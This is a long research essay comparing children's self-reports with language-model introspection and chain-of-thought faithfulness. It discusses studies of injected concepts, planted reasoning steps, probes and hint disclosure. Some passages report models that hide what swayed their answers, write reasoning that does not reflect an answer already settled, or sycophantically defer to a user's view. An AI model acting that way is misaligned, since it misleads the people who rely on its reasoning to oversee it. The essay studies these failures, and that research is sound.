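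Injected concepts don't have this problem, because the researcher knows what is there. Lederman and Mahowald looked inside their models on trials where the model coherently denied a real injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, but late layers reversed this. On ordinary questions whose answer is no, an injection instead made "yes" less likely. In some of the denials, then, the model had registered the injection before denying it.

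Nobody has found evidence that a five-year-old who says she wasn't thinking has learned to suppress a correct answer. She either doesn't expect the mind to be active at rest or didn't pay attention to her thought while she was having it. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of people's streams of thought and can explain the idea to a child, so it hardly lacks the concept. It may have learned that assistants answer such questions with "No."

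The two errors sound alike but call for different remedies. Telling a child that people are always thinking about something might prompt her to look for her own thoughts, whereas a model already has that information and may need training that stops rewarding the denial. Such training could go wrong by producing a model like the base version of Gemma, which readily reported injected thoughts but did so just as often when there were none.

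## Whether written reasoning becomes a truer record in larger models

A four-year-old doing a jigsaw may mutter "not that one, I need a corner" with nobody listening. Psychologists call this private speech. It is children's closest equivalent to a chain of thought, because it happens while they work on the problem rather than afterwards, when someone asks for an explanation.

Jean Piaget described private speech in the 1920s and took it as a failure to adapt to a listener. Lev Vygotsky argued that children use it to guide themselves, as adults once guided them by talking, and that it later becomes silent inner speech. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report in *Inner Speech* (2015) that private speech usually begins at two or three, is common between three and eight, and peaks at around five. It then fades into whispers and inaudible muttering. Many older children and adults still talk to themselves,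 but it may help them less. In a study of five- to seventeen-year-olds by Winsler and Naglieri, only the five-year-olds did better when they talked aloud more.

Children also talk to themselves more when a task is hard. Fernyhough and Fradley (2005), in *Private speech on an executive task*, gave 46 five- and six-year-olds puzzles in which they had to rearrange objects on poles to match a pattern. The children's private speech increased as the puzzles got harder. Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, write that people of any age talk to themselves more while they are struggling with a task and less as they improve at it.

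The age at which the talk fades depends on the task. *Applying how adults rehearse to understand how rehearsal may develop* describes a 1966 experiment by Flavell and colleagues in which children had to remember a series of pictures in order. The children wore a toy space helmet that hid their eyes but not their mouths, so a lip-reader could watch them without making them self-conscious. Whispering and silent mouthing increased from age five to seven to ten. The older children had probably learned that repeating the pictures' names helps, but still found the task hard enough to need this help.

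Psychologists can test whether children need this talk by blocking it, for example by having the children repeat a word while they solve a puzzle. In one experiment that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough review, repeating a word made children worse at the pole puzzle, but tapping a foot did not. One study found that adults needed more moves when this talk was blocked, but another found no effect. Adults may therefore depend less on words for this puzzle, perhaps because they are better at picturing the moves.

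If models develop as children do, a more capable model should stop needing written steps for easy problems but still need them for hard ones. Unlike a child, it may keep writing the steps for easy problems because it was trained to show its working. It would then be like a pupil who knows that 27 + 38 is 65 but has to write out the carrying anyway.

Models can imitate private speech. Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a small child alone in a room with building blocks, and sorted its 509 remarks into ten types. The mix of types correlated at 0.93 with that of Turkish children in free play, but at only 0.01 with that of children in an older study who had a set goal. The two groups of children also correlated weakly with each other (0.13). GPT-4o had no blocks, so its remarks can't have helped it build anything. To find out whether written reasoning affects a model's answers, researchers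 have to interfere with the reasoning.

### Relying on the steps and disclosing the causes

A chain of thought shows reliance if the model's answer depends on the written steps, and disclosure if those steps mention what influenced the answer. It can have either property without the other.

In the earlier example, a model changed its answer from Jupiter to Saturn because a professor favoured Saturn, then wrote that Saturn spins very fast. If researchers replaced that sentence with "Saturn spins very slowly" and the model went back to Jupiter, this would show that its answer relied on what it had written, even though the text didn't disclose the professor's influence. Another model might disclose that influence and then write three sentences about Saturn that make no difference to its answer.

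### Does the answer change without the reasoning?

The best-known early evidence on how a model's size affects its reliance on written reasoning comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, once with a chain of thought and once without, and counted how often the answer changed. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters often changed their answers less, but they also gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, so they probably couldn't make good use of it.

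The difficulty of the task also affected how much models relied on their written reasoning. When the researchers cut short the largest model's reasoning, its answers to school science questions changed less than 10% of the time, while its answers to algebra problems changed more than 60% of the time. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning if they were larger or if the sum was easier.

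Studies of private speech would lead us to expect this, but there are two problems with the measure. First, matching answers show that a model didn't need its written reasoning, but the model may still have used that reasoning, just as a child who knows that 7 + 5 is 12 may still count on her fingers. Second, a model can give the same answer twice because it can't solve the problem.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined the problem of clueless models. A weak model may choose option A whatever the question, so its answer never changes and it appears to ignore its reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked the question again without reasoning, and calculated

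corrected score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning ÷ share of letters unchanged by shuffling.

A model that always chooses A scores 100% ÷ 100% = 1. A capable model follows the right answer to its new position, so with four options it picks the same letter only about 25% of the time. If reasoning leaves 80% of the capable model's answers unchanged, that model scores 80% ÷ 25% = 3.2. A higher score means less reliance on reasoning, so the weak model no longer appears to rely on its reasoning less than the capable one does.

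With this correction, the small models' apparent lack of reliance on their reasoning largely disappeared. Larger versions of Llama 2 still seemed to rely on their reasoning less than smaller ones did, but accuracy now explained 74% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the score measures faithfulness, since it would imply that a model's explanations become less faithful whenever the model gets better at a task. The score may only show how often a model can do without written reasoning. That is still relevant to the prediction, but it doesn't show what the model does with the steps once it has written them.

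### One wrong step in a box puzzle

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this by changing a written step and checking whether the model used the changed version. The model tracked four letters in four numbered boxes as pairs of boxes swapped contents, writing down what every box contained after each swap. Xin then replaced one of these lines with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue. The table shows such a puzzle, with four swaps and the wrong line after the second.

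| Step | Correct contents of boxes 1–4 | Contents if the model follows the wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap 2 and 3 | B C A D | C B A D (planted) |
| Swap 1 and 4 | D C A B | D B A C |
| Swap 3 and 4 | D C B A | D B C A |

A model that answers D C B A must have disregarded the planted line and worked out the swaps again from the start, while one that answers D B C A has relied on that line. Any other answer means the model has lost track. Each arrangement has exactly one correct successor, so nobody has to judge what the model "really" thought.

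Xin tested each of 25 open models on 1,800 puzzles with 2 to 24 swaps. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Here are the results for the post-trained versions of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Solves two swaps without writing | Solves four or more swaps without writing | Follows the planted line | Follows it when the model's own earlier steps were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 4% | 18% | 44% |
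| 1.7 billion | 23% | 5% | 85% | 86% |
| 4 billion | 46% | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 45% | 5% | 94% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 58% | 4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The base versions of Qwen3 showed a similar rise, from 16% to 97%. Gemma 3 (from 27% to 98%) and Llama 3 (from 7% to 73%) did too, although the largest Llama model tested had only 8 billion parameters. No model corrected the planted mistake more than 6% of the time.

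The smallest models usually gave an answer that fitted neither the correct line nor the planted one, so their low rates show that they had lost track, not that they ignored their own text. Across all 25 models, how often a model followed the planted line correlated at 0.99 with how often it got the steps right. To separate reliance from ability, Xin looked only at puzzles on which the model had written correct steps up to the planted line, and larger models still followed that line more often. But this controls only for earlier mistakes. A small model could get three steps right and then get the fifth wrong, so some of the remaining difference may still be due to ability.

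Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depend less on their written reasoning, while Xin found that they depend on it more. Xin attributes this to a difference in the tasks. Larger models could answer many of the exam questions without written reasoning, but no model could track four or more swaps without it. When a model can't do a task internally, it does the work in the text, and a more capable model does so more consistently.

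This explanation is plausible, but it seems incomplete given Xin's figures. The largest Qwen3 model could solve 58% of the two-swap puzzles without writing anything. If it relied on its text only when necessary, it should often have rejected the planted line on those puzzles. Yet it failed to follow that line on only 0.4% of all 1,800 puzzles, or about seven. Even if all seven had two swaps, it followed the line on at least 97% of the 300 two-swap puzzles. So a model may use written steps that it doesn't need. The test encourages this by giving the model a half-finished solution to continue. A pupil given a worksheet with the first lines filled in would probably trust them too.

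Models can recover from a wrong step more easily in a math problem than in a box puzzle. Xin cites experiments by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal in which larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones after researchers put errors into their mathematical reasoning. If a line gives 27 + 38 as 75, the model can still check it against the question. A box puzzle also contains the original swaps, but the model would have to redo all of them to notice the mistake.

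The box puzzle is only one task, and Xin tested no model above 14 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models also ran with their long "thinking" mode switched off, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. Post-training made little difference to reliance in models with at least 4 billion parameters, but that may also change with long reasoning.

### Sentences that make no difference

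Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested much larger models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time. On school mathematics problems, a deletion changed GPT-5.4's answer 9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6's 5% of the time. It changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 91% and 93% of the time for two DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The larger DeepSeek model is more than twice the size of the smaller one, but their rates were nearly the same.

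If deleting one sentence of a model's reasoning rarely changes its answer, that doesn't always mean the model can do without the reasoning. Kimi K2.5 solved about 96% of the mathematics problems when it reasoned in writing and 2% when it had to answer directly, but deleting a single sentence changed only 1% of its answers. Its reasoning may repeat important numbers, or the remaining sentences may be enough to reconstruct the missing one.

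Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks explains why individual steps matter in some models and not in others. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that the models differ. Companies often don't say how they trained a model, and the researchers classified one version of Grok-4 as lacking such training partly because of how it behaved in their tests. But their figures show that two powerful models can rely on single steps to very different degrees.

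### Deciding before the reasoning is finished

A model may also settle on an answer early and keep writing as if undecided. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. At each point in the reasoning, they compared the probe's prediction with one from another language model given only the text so far. They also interrupted the original model and made it answer at once.

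The results depended on the difficulty of the questions. On general exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could predict the final answer from early in the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probe and from the text both started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference in how fast the two predictions improved, so zero means the text reveals the answer at the same pace as the internal activity. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 on the general questions and 0.01 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.44 and 0.23, so its text lagged somewhat even on hard questions.

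In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written a word. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In another example, it had to predict the output of a line of Python code. It first leaned towards an answer that would be right in an older version of Python, then noted which version the question specified. Its text and its internal activity changed at about the same time.

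Boppana and colleagues also compared five sizes of DeepSeek-R1 on the general questions. At the start of the reasoning, the probe did barely better than chance on the model with 1.5 billion parameters and best on the one with 671 billion. Its results were similar for the three sizes in between, from 7 to 32 billion. The smaller models' text tracked their internal activity more closely in the first half of the reasoning, though the largest model's text caught up faster. So on questions of fixed difficulty, the larger model seems to need its reasoning less. However, the four smaller models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they differ from it in more than size.

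A probe can show that information about the answer is present without showing that the model has settled on an answer. But results from stopping the reasoning early support the idea that much of it was unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's answer, they cut 68% of the text on the general questions and kept 97% of the accuracy.

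Some of the visible hesitation reflected real uncertainty. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about twice as common in responses where the probe's confidence was not consistently high. But these steps didn't reliably occur when the probe's prediction shifted, so a reader could use them as a rough sign of uncertainty in the response as a whole, but not to find the step where the model's internal answer changed.

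Children's private speech may also be partly for an audience. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a study in which three- and four-year-olds commented aloud on a sorting task more often when someone else was in the room, while their mumbling didn't change. Models have been encouraged much more than children to keep talking. Reports from late 2026 suggest that frontier models can solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, so a task that requires written steps today may not require them for long.

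### Do larger models mention what swayed them?

Young's experiment with planted hints, described earlier, measures how often models disclose the hints that influenced them. Among the 12 open models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of this variation (R² = 0.07, where 1 would mean that size explained all of it). QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but one disclosed hints 56.3% of the time and the other 81.0%. Young concludes that a model's family and training predict disclosure better than its size does.

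However, the result depends on what counts as size. Several of these models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Young counted only the ones used. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, counts as a model with 5 billion parameters. If we count all the parameters, the five models with more than 100 billion disclosed hints 80% of the time on average, compared with 64% for the six models with 32 billion or fewer. (This leaves out Seed-1.6-Flash, because ByteDance hasn't said how large it is.) The six models that answered most accurately without hints also disclosed hints more often (78%) than the other six (60%).

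These averages don't show that size or ability causes disclosure, because the larger models also come from different companies and were trained differently. But given these averages, the weak relationship Young found is not good evidence that scale is irrelevant. Hase and Potts developed a method called counterfactual simulation training to make written reasoning more faithful. They found that without it, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones.

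Young's figures also depend on the method of detecting mentions. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, and a combination of keyword searches and three other models as a check. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with Sonnet as judge, at 68.3%, but first under the check, at 98.9%. Two OLMo models are the closest thing in the study to a comparison by size within a family. The version with 32 billion parameters disclosed hints more often than the one with 7 billion when Sonnet was the judge (81.0% to 56.9%), but less often under the check (71.9% to 80.2%). Both methods put the larger and more accurate groups of models ahead on average, and both put Seed-1.6-Flash last.

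### The talk that doesn't go silent

The prediction from private speech is right about what models need. As they become more capable, they can answer more easy questions without written steps, but they still need those steps for problems too long to solve internally, so size alone doesn't make written reasoning a better or worse record. On a puzzle with 24 swaps, a larger model's text is a better guide to how it reached its answer, because it keeps track of the boxes there. But on an easy exam question the text may be a worse guide, because the model may have settled on the answer before it started to write.

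The prediction is less accurate for models that no longer need the steps. Children gradually stop talking themselves through a task as it becomes easy, so the absence of talk is a clue that they no longer find it hard. A model can write out steps whether or not it needs them, and the Qwen3 results suggest that it may follow those steps even when it could have found the answer without them.

Research on private speech gives no clear prediction about disclosure, because the studies above examined whether talking helps children, not whether children mention everything that influences them. An experimenter could test this by leaving a picture of a wrong solution next to the pole puzzle and checking whether the children who copy it say so as they work.

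Following a single model through its training would also help. Xin tried this with eight checkpoints of OLMo 2, but even the best checkpoint wrote correct steps only 20% of the time, so the test gave no evidence about whether the model relied on what it wrote. An easier puzzle with three boxes might work. Researchers could record when the model first solves two-swap puzzles without writing, then three-swap puzzles, and plant a wrong line in its written steps at each checkpoint. If models are like children, they should stop following the planted line on two-swap puzzles first, soon after they learn to solve them without writing.

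## Whether accurate self-report can be taught

In most of the experiments so far, any improvement in self-reports came as children grew older or as developers trained models for other purposes. A teacher can also try to improve a child's self-reports directly, and researchers have begun to do the same with models. To do this, they need a way to tell a good report from a bad one.

### Feedback and extra time for children

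Confidence is one of the easier kinds of self-report to teach, because a teacher can check it against the student's results. Urban and Urban (2021), in *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring*, gave 40 children aged five and six 12 number patterns to complete. After each pattern, the children rated how sure they were that they had solved it. The experimenter then told half of them whether their answer was right, and all the children rated how sure they were that they would solve the next one. On an index where 0 means that confidence matches performance, predictions for the next pattern scored 0.40 in the feedback group and 0.63 in the other group. Feedback accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores, which is a large effect. A second experiment, with 59 children and patterns of objects, had similar results.

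Hearing "wrong" might lower a child's confidence without helping her to spot her mistakes. These children solved only about a third of the patterns, so they would have seemed more accurate if they had just become less confident about every answer. Urban and Urban argue that the children used the experimenter's last verdict as an anchor, which pulled their later estimates towards it. Children in the feedback group were significantly less sure of a wrong answer if they had just heard that their previous answer was wrong. For wrong answers in general, the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance. But the two estimates were close, so this is only weak evidence that the children relied more on the last verdict than on their experience of the new pattern. The experiment also had no later test without feedback, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

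In *The role of metacognitive experience*, Kolloff, Ger and Roebers (2025) tested whether the effects of feedback carry over to a different task. In 12 sessions on a tablet, kindergarteners learned which foods various animals eat, picked each animal's food from four pictures and rated their confidence on a scale of smiley faces. One group heard whether each answer was right, and another also heard whether their confidence had matched the result. A third group played an unrelated attention game. Before and after the training, all 214 children took a test with Japanese characters and a thermometer scale, so a habit of choosing a particular smiley wouldn't help.

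The training made no detectable difference on this test. Overconfidence fell slightly, from an average of 0.34 to 0.28, but it fell in all three groups. The gap between children's confidence in right and wrong answers hardly changed, going from 0.51 to 0.53 points on the seven-point scale. Older children may benefit more. Kolloff and colleagues cite a study by Buehler and others in which seven- and eight-year-olds improved after six sessions of feedback on their confidence, but not after hearing only whether they were right. In another study, such feedback helped six-year-olds recognise their mistakes, but they remained highly confident about roughly 70% of them.

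Children also judge their answers a little better if they have to wait first. In *Stop and think*, Wacker and Roebers (2022) tested 393 children from kindergarten and second grade. Some had to wait eight seconds between choosing an answer and rating their confidence, while a cartoon child on the screen showed them how to stop and think. The gap between their ratings for right and wrong answers averaged 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 for children who didn't wait, and their overconfidence was 0.21 instead of 0.28. The wait explained only about 1% of the variation in scores, and both age groups benefited about equally. The researchers didn't test whether the children judged better later, without the wait, so the study doesn't show that they learned anything from it.

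### Showing a model correct reports

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to report their preferences. As in the washing-machine experiments described earlier, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini first learned the random preferences of 100 characters from examples of the characters' choices. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind the models' own choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Versions without this training had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy.

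The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters, one example each, tested them on the other 50, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The average correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Since the weights are random, knowing how Macbeth chooses a flat doesn't help a model guess how Thor chooses a fridge. The models must have become better at reporting information they already had. Fifty examples also seem too few to build a new ability, so the training may mainly have taught the models how to express what they could already detect.

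The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had trained into them. For 100 new characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is more useful, but common sense could explain more of it. A model's choice of cereal for Jean Valjean probably reflects what people generally like, so the training may have made the model better at guessing that. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. Learning the preferences might also have given the models a separate tendency to report them. Accurate reports can emerge without any training on reports, as they did in Qwen3.

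*Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends this kind of training to many other learned behaviours. The ability to report them generalises well beyond the training examples, but this study also leaves the question of strict introspection to future work.

### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to report a state the researchers had created. They injected the pattern for a concept into one of ten sentences as a model read them, and the model had to say which sentence it was. They avoided yes-or-no questions because injections made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model more likely to say yes to anything. The effect was just as strong when they asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

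The table shows how often the models picked the right sentence, averaged over many layers and injection strengths. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The tested concepts did not appear in the training.

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The smallest model improved most, but it also had more room to improve, because the two larger models were already right every time at their best settings before training. The test may also have favoured the smallest model. In training, the researchers injected patterns only into the first 16 layers, which are all of the smallest model's layers but only about half of the larger models' layers. The tests covered the full depth of each model.

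Hahami and colleagues also asked the models which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task the models hadn't been trained on. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. They describe this as generalisation, but guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model's average only reached chance.

Finding the altered sentence may also require little self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from a model's internal activity. Early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Even in an untrained network with random parameters, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for chance. An injection evidently changes the internal activity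 in a way that is easy to detect, and a model can learn to detect that change without gaining access to anything else about itself.

Success after training also does not show that a model could already make the report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model that learned to name an injected pain state without error. But when models had no such training, almost every way of asking about the state produced no more reports of it than matched controls did.

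### Rewarding reasoning that reveals the hint

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to mention the hints that influence them. In the earlier example, a model switches from Jupiter to Saturn because a professor favours Saturn. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, including the professor's opinion, along with the first model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts what the first model would have answered without the professor's opinion. If the reasoning mentions only how fast Saturn spins, the simulator will probably predict Saturn and be wrong.

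The training rewards reasoning that leads the simulator to the right prediction. When the reasoning fails to do this, the model has up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it admits the professor's influence. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model may still follow the professor, as long as it discloses this.

A model could get credit for every influenced answer just by always blaming the hint. To prevent this, Hase and Potts use the score

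score = √(share of influenced answers identified × share of uninfluenced answers identified).

A model that always attributes its answers to the hint scores √(1 × 0) = 0. If the simulator identifies 50% of the influenced answers and 98% of the others, the score is √(0.5 × 0.98) = 0.7, or 70%.

Before training, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35% on hints that were not used in the training. After training, the smaller model scored 61% and the larger one 70%. Scores did not improve steadily with size, however, because the largest model did not clearly outperform one with 30 billion parameters.

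The training helped less with some other influences. For hints against an answer, such as a comment in code marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, and found no transfer between these changes and hints. A model that had learned to notice whatever influenced it should have done better.

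The training may also change how a model reaches its answer. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B agreed, explaining that it was only a minor offence. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. Perhaps it had always deferred to the user and now reported doing so. Or it may have learned to form its own view and then defer to the user's. In that case, the training made the report true by changing the behaviour, as training in self-prediction sometimes does.

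### Three ways to earn the same reward

A trainer can reward only the reports she can check. Suppose she asks a model 100 questions, 80 hard and 20 easy, and a professor suggests a wrong answer to each. She asks the questions again without his suggestions and finds that they changed the model's answers on 72 hard questions and 2 easy ones. She then rewards the model for correctly saying whether the professor influenced each answer. The table shows three things the model might learn.

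| What the model learns | When it says it was influenced | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Access: to detect the influence | On the 74 questions where it was | 100 |
| A better theory: models give in on hard questions | On all 80 hard questions | 90 |
| The expected words: trainers like admissions | On all 100 questions | 74 |

In practice, a model's access to its own states would be imperfect, so a score of 90 might come from that access or from the theory that hard questions make models give in. The difference matters when the trainer asks about something she can't check, such as whether the model felt any reluctance to give in. If she rewards the answer that sounds most sincere, she may only teach the model to sound sincere. If she doesn't train it on such questions, she has to hope that what it learned from the questions she can check carries over. If it learned only the theory, nothing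 it learned would help it answer.

Researchers can use three controls to tell these possibilities apart. They can test the model on held-out states, for which it has never seen a correct report, to see whether it has only memorised what to say. They can train an outside predictor, a second model that learns from the same reports, to see whether it does equally well by using a theory. They can also run a causal test, changing the state without changing the text and checking whether the report changes.

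Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show why the causal test is necessary. They trained models to report low-level signals, such as how active a single neuron (one of the network's computing units) was at a particular word. The models' reports were accurate even on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often didn't match the new value. Reports on neurons in late layers were mostly no better than chance. If a neuron is usually active at the word "bread", a model can report high activity just because it sees the word, which is an example of causal bypassing.

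The researchers largely fixed this by replacing the neuron's values during training as well, and rewarding the model for reporting the new ones. The reports then tracked the neuron's value much more closely and were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the models still couldn't report on neurons or layers that were not in their training, so they had learned to read particular signals without gaining a general ability to inspect themselves.

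The next table shows which controls each study used.

| Study | Held-out states | Outside predictor | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | Other characters and untrained preferences | Only versions without the preference training | No |
| Hahami and colleagues | New concepts | No | Yes, by injection |
| Hase and Potts | New hints | Only a simulator that couldn't see the reasoning | Partly: they removed the hint, which also changes the text |
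| Tang and colleagues | New text, neurons and layers | No | Yes, by replacing values |

In their study of self-prediction, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same reports as the first. None of the four studies included this comparison, so their results are better evidence that training can make reports accurate, and sometimes grounded, than that it gives a model privileged access.

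Atkinson and colleagues' comparison between choosing and reporting may help with reports that nobody can check, because it doesn't use the content of the report. But they could validate the comparison only on preferences they already knew.

### Correcting a thought that nobody else can see

Adults who correct a child's account of her own mind face the same difficulty as the trainer. In the Bern training, researchers told one group of children whether their confidence matched the result, but couldn't see how sure each child really was. Suppose a girl has no idea what an animal eats, picks one of the four foods at random and truthfully says she is unsure. She has a one in four chance of being right, and if she is, she will hear that her confidence didn't match, even though she described her doubt correctly.

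Checking a child's account of her method is harder still. If she rounds but says she carried the 1, her teacher may well praise the explanation. The teacher could watch for finger-counting or time the answer, as Siegler and Stern did, but teachers correct most classroom answers with much less evidence.

Kolloff and colleagues suggest telling children that a slow answer probably means they are unsure. This would give a child a better theory of her own doubt, but anyone timing her answers could apply the same theory. The advice would also have helped little in their own test, where slow answers were hardly more likely to be wrong than fast ones (a correlation of −0.05).

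Correction may still work if the child already has some sense of her doubt and only needs to learn to express it. Even before any training, the kindergarteners rated right answers higher than wrong ones. But a teacher can't set a child's doubt to a chosen level and reward her for reporting it, as Tang and colleagues could with a neuron.

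## Where the comparison between models and children breaks down

The predictions in the earlier sections took a finding about children and applied it to models. They rest on an argument by analogy:

1. Reporting on oneself poses the same problem to children and to models.
2. A model's size, or the amount of training it has had, plays the part of a child's age.
3. Whatever makes children better at reporting on themselves also acts on models.
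4. So the order in which children learn, and the mistakes they make on the way, predict what models will do.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case about language, citing "striking parallels" between how models and children learn. Some of its evidence is weak. When researchers told models to write as children of different ages, their language grew more complex with the age they were given. This only shows that the models know how children of each age talk, as a novelist might. The review also cites a study of checkpoints in which a model's internal patterns changed during training much as children's brains change as they mature. That is better evidence, but it concerns language rather than self-report.

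The conclusion could still be true even if a premise is false, because any learner does some things in the same order, such as using a rule before describing it.

### Learning the words before the states

When a parent asks a toddler "Are you sure?", the toddler is often hesitating, so she can connect "sure" with how she feels. During pretraining, a model learns to predict "I'm not sure" in text that expresses someone else's uncertainty. The model may be more or less certain of the next word, but nothing in pretraining indicates that the phrase can describe this kind of uncertainty. The model also learns how adults talk about minds before it has any preferences as an assistant to describe.

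A model might therefore answer questions about minds fluently without having learned what a child learns. Researchers can check this with tests of theory of mind, the understanding of what people know, want and believe. In the best-known test, a boy named Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) cites the original study, in which none of the three- to four-year-olds said that Maxi would look in the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such problems, about as many as six-year-olds do.

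That score doesn't mean GPT-4 has the mind of a six-year-old, because models can make quite different mistakes from children. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on 192 versions of a similar story. In one, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The model then completes a final sentence that begins "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The table shows how often OLMo 2 models gave the right place at the end of pretraining. Guessing would be right half the time.

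| Parameters | David was out, "goes to get" | David was out, "thinks" | David watched, "goes to get" | David watched, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always answered that David would go to the fridge, which is the mistake three-year-olds make. The larger models made the opposite mistake with "thinks", which usually led them to answer that David thought the wine was still in the garage, even when he had watched Marta move it. Young children find true beliefs easier than false ones, but larger models did better than smaller ones on false beliefs and worse on true ones.

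Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models have learned how people use the word "thinks". We tend to say "David thinks" when David may be wrong, and "David knows" when he is right. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, so the models may have picked up a real feature of adult speech and relied on it too much.

Models can also find skills that children learn late easier than ones they learn early. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 46 kinds of multiple-choice problem. GPT-5.1 got 96% right on emotions that people hide but only 62% on whether someone knows something given what they have seen, which children understand earlier than hidden emotions. One reason may be that novels often explain hidden feelings but rarely need to spell out that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is inside. Turning the tasks into text may also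 have made the early ones harder, because a child usually has a real box in front of her.

All these problems are about other people. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) used a text game to compare them with questions about the model's own knowledge. Suppose you put a stapler in a bag and leave the room while your teammate stays behind. You will later score one point if you can name what is in the bag. Before then, you can ask your teammate and lose half a point, or pass and lose nothing. You should ask, because someone may have changed the contents while you were away. If you had never left, you should pass, because you would already know what is in the bag. In other rounds the teammate has to name the contents, and you decide whether to tell him what they are.

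When the models had to act without writing out their reasoning, the newest of the 28 matched people at tracking what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. The ten human players did well at both. Young children, by contrast, seem to admit their own ignorance before they point out other people's.

However, the two kinds of round also differ in what the story includes. The story describes the switch when the teammate has missed it, but mentions no switch when the player is the ignorant one. The model then has to consider that something might have happened that the story left out, and it may instead treat what it has read as everything that happened. To compare the order fairly, researchers would need to match the rounds and play the game with young children too.

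### Size, training time and age

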